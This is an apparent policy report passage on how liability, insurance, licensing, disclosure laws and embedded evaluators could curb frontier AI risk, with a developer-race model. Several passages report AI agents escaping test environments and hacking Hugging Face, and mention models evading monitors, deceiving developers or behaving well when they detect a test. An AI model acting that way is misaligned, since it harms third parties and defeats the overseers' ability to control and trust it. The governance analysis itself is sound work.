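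Suppose the drug-trial system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. Suppose also that it was expected to do $50 million of compensable harm, and that one patient's injuries cost $5 million. Those injuries are a tenth of the expected compensable harm, so the patient receives a tenth of N, or $100 million, if the injury is as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury. If the tie is half as close, the patient receives $50 million. Across all the expected cases, the developer pays about $1 billion, which is the cost of the risk it took.

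This ingenious scheme would have given OpenAI more to fear from the Hugging Face break-in than ordinary damages do. The intruding agents reached five customer datasets, so compensation might be small, but under the scheme a jury could also have made OpenAI pay for the harm similar agents might do elsewhere.

The scheme needs a large change in American law. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based such damages on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the possibility that punitive damages for harm that did not happen would violate the constitutional right to due process. It also casts doubt on whether they would make developers more careful, because they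 would be such a noisy signal of which risks to reduce.

Most of the noise comes from N. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the bill in the drug-trial example is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Weil suggests that tests of dangerous capabilities could narrow the range. Tests can show that a model is able to do something terrible, but measuring how likely it is to do so is much harder.

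The scheme also fails if near misses are rare. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion at one time. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. If there are only 10, they can cover up to $100 billion. Weil admits this, and also that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. EP is supposed to stop companies from doing this by tying the damages to the larger risk, but a jury would find EP even harder to estimate than N.

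Some harms are too indirect for any lawsuit, such as AI-generated misinformation that swings an election. If a developer publishes a model's weights and someone uses the model to do damage, a court might hold the developer liable. But publishing the weights may also help other companies catch up, and so lead the front-runners to rush. If a front-runner then caused an accident, Weil thinks nobody could successfully sue the developer that published the weights. A developer might also escape liability by moving to a country with weaker laws and keeping few assets where its victims live.

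Critics such as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people without paying for them. He is right about the problem, but liability for the harms that worry him most depends on whether a warning happens to come first.

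### Making developers insure themselves

Insurance lets a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. In the earlier example, a developer owns 6 and could owe damages of 16. If the law requires it to insure the full amount, an insurer that expects to pay out one time in four for a hasty developer will charge it at least 4, but can charge a careful one almost nothing. Haste then costs 4 instead of 1.5, so both developers are careful, and insurance solves the judgment-proof problem, at least in the game.

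Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause will seldom buy enough insurance to cover it unless they are required to. If the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000 in assets, insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

The insurer also has to be able to tell who is careful. If it can't, it will charge both developers the same, and neither can lower its premium by being careful. Insurance then weakens the incentive to take care, because a developer that used to risk losing its 6 no longer risks anything. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they can't. An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but it is much harder to check whether a developer's monitoring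 would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

Weil wants developers to be required to buy insurance before training a model and before releasing it, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that underrated the risks would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it at a price it could afford. Shavell notes that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets, even when their work would do more good than harm. In AI, that would mean start-ups and academic groups.

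#### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The usual model for compulsory insurance is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 because private companies would not build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage per plant, so the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million.

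Reactor owners have since taken over the second layer of coverage from the government. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owner of *every* large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any costs beyond that.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Weil opposes using it as a model for AI. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents. He also thinks a regulator knows how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI. He blames the combination of liability and strict regulation for nearly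 halting the growth of nuclear power.

AI incidents may also be harder to define than nuclear ones. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes about what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. A release of radiation is fairly easy to recognise, but if 700 AI agents attack one company over two and a half days, an insurer could count that as one incident or 700, and the policy's limits might apply very differently.

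Making nuclear reactor owners pay for one another's accidents gives them a reason to monitor each other. A proposal described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would do this for AI by having developers jointly cover any damages that one of them couldn't pay. Riskier developers would pay more, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. In the worked game, this would make a developer's haste expensive for its rival, which would then want to prevent it. But computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, so two equally large companies would pay the same even if only one was careful. The formula would not reward caution unless it also included some measure of safety work.

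Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that frontier developers set up a jointly owned insurer. It would set safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Members would be better than outsiders at judging one another's precautions, the task ordinary insurers find hardest. However, they would also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet. Dattani, who co-founded a company that insures AI agents, argues that members would enforce the standards because their own money would be at stake.

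#### What insurers are doing about AI

Insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for insurance policies, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

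Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by chatbot mistakes. Such policies mainly protect businesses that use AI and do little to price the risk of a catastrophe at a frontier developer. Anthropic has told investors that this risk may exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government should insure these risks and charge developers premiums based on how dangerous their work is. A developer whose work carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would pay $1 billion. This is the same sum as under Weil's formula, but the developer would pay it up front rather than after a near miss. The government would still have to estimate the risk, but one agency could do so more consistently than many juries.

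Private insurers could help reduce even risks that they would never agree to cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that precautions against large, insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two share causes. A secure test environment, for example, protects against both a costly break-in and a model's permanent escape.

### Does liability make companies more careful?

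Evidence from other industries suggests that insurance can make firms more careful, but that the effect depends heavily on the details. The best example is underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. American states often paid for clean-ups from public funds that charged careful and careless owners the same. When Michigan closed its fund, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with neighbouring states and found that the change cut leaks by more than 20%. Insurers can inspect a tank for age and corrosion, so the conditions for compulsory insurance were close to ideal.

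Insurance can make people less careful when insurers know little about how they behave, as research on car insurance suggests. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in the American states from 1970 to 1998. Deaths rose in states that adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. This is evidence that liability had been making people drive more carefully. But deaths also rose as more drivers bought insurance, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose and their insurers couldn't watch them drive.

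More liability does not always save lives. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied non-traffic accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000 and found that most reforms that made lawsuits less rewarding were associated with fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that helps doctors, though less obviously to a race between frontier developers.

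Liability can also become so unpredictable that insurers withdraw. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that by the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and local governments were struggling to find affordable insurance. It adds that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce a public finding of fact or a precedent that other companies can follow. Both problems could be worse in AI, where insurers have few past claims to learn from and a precedent could be out of date within a year.

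### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* traces the rules to 1985, when software was a much smaller part of what people bought.

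An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm too difficult to prove, a court can presume it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for instance, leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

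The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. It also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI's agents came from an internal test. Makers can also usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help developers who don't fully understand their own models.

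In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and help European companies compete. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to also cover testing and development, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already contains all the rules Europe needs.

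### Bills in the US Congress

In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly rely on state law and on general rules against negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices. Anthropic has warned that the law has not yet settled who is liable for what an autonomous AI system does (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills and listed only one as enacted by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent.

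Members of Congress have proposed extending liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over dangerous AI systems as they can over any other product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also introduced a bill in autumn 2026 that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when AI agents hack into other systems.

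Announcing his plans for this legislation, Hawley said it would make developers liable for *reckless* design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is normally harder to prove than negligence because it involves knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. At Hawley's hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that criminal laws against hacking often require proof of intent, which is difficult to apply when an AI agent did the hacking. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China.

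Some legislators want to limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make when using the developers' tools. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how its model works and where it tends to fail. This protection is reasonable if the professional is better placed to catch the mistake, but it would give the developer less reason to correct faults it had already disclosed.

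### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, on grounds that include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the profits from the alleged misconduct, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, accusing OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

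In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Altman could pay only a tiny part of what the company could, but personal liability may influence a manager who would otherwise let shareholders and insurers bear the losses from a risky decision.

California's lawsuit of 16 November is the first by a state to focus on the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the state was singling out one company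 over a problem that every major developer has found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is less than OpenAI could lose by delaying a model for a day. If each misled user counted as a violation instead, ten million users would bring the penalty to $25 billion per entity. A developer can't plan around such a wide range, although the upper end might push it to take more care.

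Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but an unreleased model in an internal test earns no revenue. It would also be hard to estimate how much faster OpenAI moved because its safeguards were weak. The court orders he is seeking may matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. But the orders would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could go on testing as before unless they feared being sued next.

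## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, so it binds every developer at once and before any harm happens, unlike a court order against one company.

Suppose neither developer in the worked game may release a model until a regulator confirms that the company kept up the agreed level of safety work. If the rule works perfectly, haste is no longer possible, and both developers earn 6 instead of 4 without having to trust each other.

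A developer could still break the rule, but a regulator can easily notice that a company is selling a model without a licence. In the liability example, damages had to exceed 12 because courts held a hasty developer liable only one time in four. If a regulator catches nine unlicensed releases in ten, a fine of 3.4 is enough to deter them. The regulator will find it much harder to tell which models deserve a licence.

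### How regulators approve aircraft and drugs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agrees with a manufacturer on which rules a new aircraft design must meet and how the company will show that it does. Engineers then do calculations, ground tests and test flights. If the design passes, the manufacturer gets a type certificate, but it needs further approvals for its factory and for each aircraft. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. Manufacturers rarely separate the cost of certification from the cost of designing the aircraft, which often exceeds $10 billion for a new airliner.

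A drug company needs permission before it first tests a drug on people and again before it sells the drug. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. Trials take up most of that time. The US Food and Drug Administration normally reviews the results in less than a year, and in the 2026 fiscal year it charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) estimated in the medical journal JAMA that developing a new drug typically costs about $1 billion, including the cost of failed candidates.

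AI developers could not wait seven years for approval, because their models would be obsolete by then. A mandatory delay of weeks or months would hurt them less than it seems, because their rivals would have to wait too. A company that waits two months voluntarily gives its rivals two months to get ahead. Customers would bear much of the burden of a mandatory delay, because they would get useful models later.

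Aviation regulators also have a much clearer standard to apply. They expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers have methods for estimating whether a design meets that standard. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the chance that an AI model will escape its developer's control.

### Designing a licence for frontier AI

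A licensing law first has to define which models need a licence. Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments. The definition would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly a month's work for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

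Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can predict it before training begins. But it doesn't directly measure danger, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Anthropic suggests that governments may later need a trigger based on capability. That would target danger more directly, but someone would have to test a model to determine whether the law's testing requirement applied to it.

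The developer then has to submit evidence. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would publish the results for each major release and a report on its overall risk every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted versions, examine the developer's most capable models, and say in a published review whether it agreed.

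Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have outside auditors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This is a much looser standard than the one for airliners. For example, a model that would bring $2 trillion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, because its expected damage is $1 trillion.

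The judge could be a government agency, a private body approved by the government, or a mix of the two. An agency is more independent of the developers, but it may not have enough experts. Such a shortage would matter under OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under a true licensing system, the developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision.

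In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the checking at first, because an independent private market for it does not yet exist. Approved private companies could gradually take over if such a market develops. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster than building a private industry from scratch.

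A licence can limit how a developer releases a model. Drug regulators approve a drug for particular uses and doses, and an AI regulator could similarly approve a model for a few vetted customers before allowing general sale. Developers change their models often, so the regulator would also need a rule for when an update requires new approval. It could adapt Anthropic's test for when a developer should publish new safety results, which is met if the model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than its predecessors or if the company has weakened the safeguards.

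Finally, the regulator needs a way to withdraw approval. When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such a shutdown in some emergencies. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a regulator would have to be more confident that the model is safe before approving their publication.

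### Unlicensed rivals, internal models and missed dangers

If only one developer in the worked game needs a licence, it is worse off than if neither did. The licence requires it to be careful, so if its rival rushes, the rival gets 8 and it gets 1. Without the licence, it could have rushed too and got 4. The rival might avoid licensing because it is abroad, willing to break the law, or too small for the law to cover. Under Anthropic's definition, a start-up that spends $900 million a year on research and has no revenue needs no evaluation, whatever it builds. Such gaps matter little while the exempt companies are far behind the leaders.

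A licence to release a model also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Developers have a growing commercial reason to use unreleased models, because these can help them build the next generation. If a hasty developer in the worked game could earn 7 from a model without selling it, it would still earn more than the 6 it could get by being careful alongside a careful rival. Strict rules for release might then lead companies to keep their riskiest models in-house for longer.

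In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to require examinations before companies deploy models internally as well as externally. In its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition also asked that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. Drug regulation is a precedent, since a company needs permission before its first human trial. But a model can do damage during training, before an examination for internal use would take place. During training, a regulator could inspect only the company's plans, security and monitoring.

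Testing can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and Anthropic's proposal would require tests of the same kind. A regulator that requires such tests also has to set rules for how developers run them.

Tests can also miss the danger in a model. Suppose a hasty developer in the worked game loses 5 through delay if the regulator rejects its model. If the tests catch 80% of hasty models, the expected penalty is 4 and both developers are careful. If they catch half, the expected penalty is 2.5 and each developer does what it expects its rival to do. If they catch only a quarter, the expected penalty is 1.25 and both developers are hasty, although the public may believe that the regulator has made their models safe.

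Even experienced regulators miss serious hazards. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's employees. Software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. FAA engineers had not fully understood how powerful Boeing had made that software late in the design. The FAA had the power to withdraw approval, but used it only after the second crash, when it grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

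A model may also behave well in an AI regulator's tests because it detects that it is being tested, so it would be unwise to let a licence replace liability. Anthropic's framework would leave developers open to lawsuits under state law even if they complied with every federal requirement.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and that models spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were doing. They suggested requiring licences to deploy models, and perhaps to develop them, as one way to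 enforce the standards.

OpenAI itself advocated licensing that year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government then came to worry more about overregulation and actively opposed attempts by states to regulate frontier AI.

In June 2026, Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding regulation modelled on the FAA. He had previously favoured rules that mainly required companies to disclose their safety practices. He now wanted the government to require testing by qualified third parties and to block or reverse the release of models that failed to meet high standards.

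Anthropic's detailed framework is milder than this comparison suggests. Developers could release a model without waiting for permission. The agency could step in if the required reports or evaluation were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, block further deployments until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options, and another option would require the agency to go to court before using any of them.

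Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act would require audits and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to suspend development matters because it could cover models that a company never intends to sell.

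In September, Senate negotiators considered a broader power that would have let the government block releases it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also have required companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Companies could have challenged a decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published a text.

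| Proposal | Who checks the model | When the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, or eventually a government agency | After a specified violation, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | CAISI's evaluation could not block release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | If the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
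| Senate draft | Not settled | If the government judged the model unsafe |

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own framework in October, which includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

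The frontier AI bills before Congress in early December will lapse unless it passes them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends. Trump may also refuse to sign them. He suggested in September that he would not sign a bill creating new rules for AI, because the government already had enough power over technology companies, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

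In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. The first two, requirements for risk assessment and for testing and auditing, continue his June proposal. The other three, which go beyond approving finished models, are evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Union has had enforceable rules for frontier models since 2 August 2026. Under its AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

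The Commission can now evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Under the Act, a developer that has met its obligations can release a model without a licence or approval from the Commission, but the Commission can act if it later finds a problem. In the worked game, the Act adds an expected penalty to haste but does not remove the option. Its deterrent effect therefore depends on how likely developers think the Commission is to investigate and punish them.

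The first test involves the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

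Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that come from *developing* them, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached other people's computers, though the companies could reply that they never intended the agents to do so. If the companies win, the Act will have the same gap as a licence that covers only release.

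### Who would gain from licensing?

Economists have long suspected that companies welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. Suspicion is reasonable when the leading AI developers ask for rules they could afford and a newcomer might not. If approval costs $5 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

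Exempting small companies, as Anthropic proposes, answers much of this objection. A growing company would still have a reason to stay below the thresholds, but by the time it reached them it could probably afford the tests. Some people might even welcome a barrier to entry, although economists' models differ on whether a race with fewer companies is safer.

Large companies can also capture regulation by getting a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, and the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The September coalition wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's framework would let a federal law override state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only on the subjects it covered.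 A company seeking weak regulation would be unlikely to ask for that condition.

Governments could abuse licensing too. A president with unrestricted power to block releases could threaten a company's whole business in a dispute like the one between Trump and Anthropic. Anthropic's proposed safeguards include quick access to the courts, equal treatment of equally capable models, and a rule that the agency can act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Under that rule, the agency might be unable to act if it spotted a danger that the evaluator had missed.

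Licensing is harder to apply to models whose weights are public. Anyone with the weights can modify a model and remove its safeguards, so a regulator would have to consider what the model could do without them. Above some level of capability, licensing might amount to a ban on publishing weights. Outside researchers would then find it harder to study the best models, and customers would depend more on a few companies. Thresholds can exempt small open models, but there is no equally good answer for the most capable ones. A regulator would have to weigh these losses against the danger of releasing a model that nobody can withdraw.

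### Licensed private regulators

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and the gap is especially large in AI. Amodei takes this objection to licensing seriously because Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its own safety policy. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort is likely to go to ones that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks may not be on the list. A company can revise its policy quickly, but changing a law takes much longer.

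Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed a way round this in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield also worked with Askell on the 2019 paper about cooperation, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company has to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods, can pay enough to hire experts, and lose their licences if they don't deliver the results. Amodei lists a narrower version as an option, in which private organisations test models against government standards.

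The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, which would push regulators to lower their standards to compete. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government eventually assign a separate verifier for each type of risk. But if developers cannot choose, private regulators have less reason to compete on price or convenience, and that competition was part of the attraction of private regulation.

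Private regulators are also difficult to judge by results when the most important result is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the companies under one regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under another have a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first regulator still has a 90% chance of having seen no catastrophe, against 99% for the second. The government would have to look at more frequent events, such as security breaches and near misses, or retest some of the approved models itself. Retesting would require some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private regulators, though fewer experts than testing every model would.

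## Disclosure, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Customers, courts, insurers and regulators can reward caution only if they can tell which developers are careful. Rivals need to know too, because in the worked game with a penalty of 2.5, a developer does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is careful, so it plans to be hasty. An outside evaluator then passes the rival. If the evaluator passes 90% of careful companies and 30% of hasty ones, the developer's estimate rises to 67%, and it becomes careful. If the evaluator instead passes 70% of hasty companies, the estimate rises only to 46%, and the developer stays hasty. The review therefore has to be hard for a hasty company to pass. If the rival fails, the developer has even more reason to be hasty, unless the failure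 also brings the rival a larger penalty.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and explain any significant change to it within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which a rule covering only releases would miss.

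New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
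| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in under 18 hours, and one with revenue of $50 billion a year takes it in in less than 11 minutes. In the worked game, such a fine would barely change the payoff for haste. The laws could still matter if disclosures lead to larger losses, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

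California's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

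The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override such laws, as the FRONTIER Act would in part.

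Anthropic has supported state laws but has also drafted a federal bill that would override parts of them. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But a leaked draft of the federal bill would have replaced so much state law that Mowshowitz thought it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

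### Evaluators inside the company

These laws mostly rely on companies to describe themselves honestly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer also host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei considers this the key step in making any slowdown agreement verifiable. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

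Anthropic announced in October that METR had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a team of six. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. The company can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the redacted content (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

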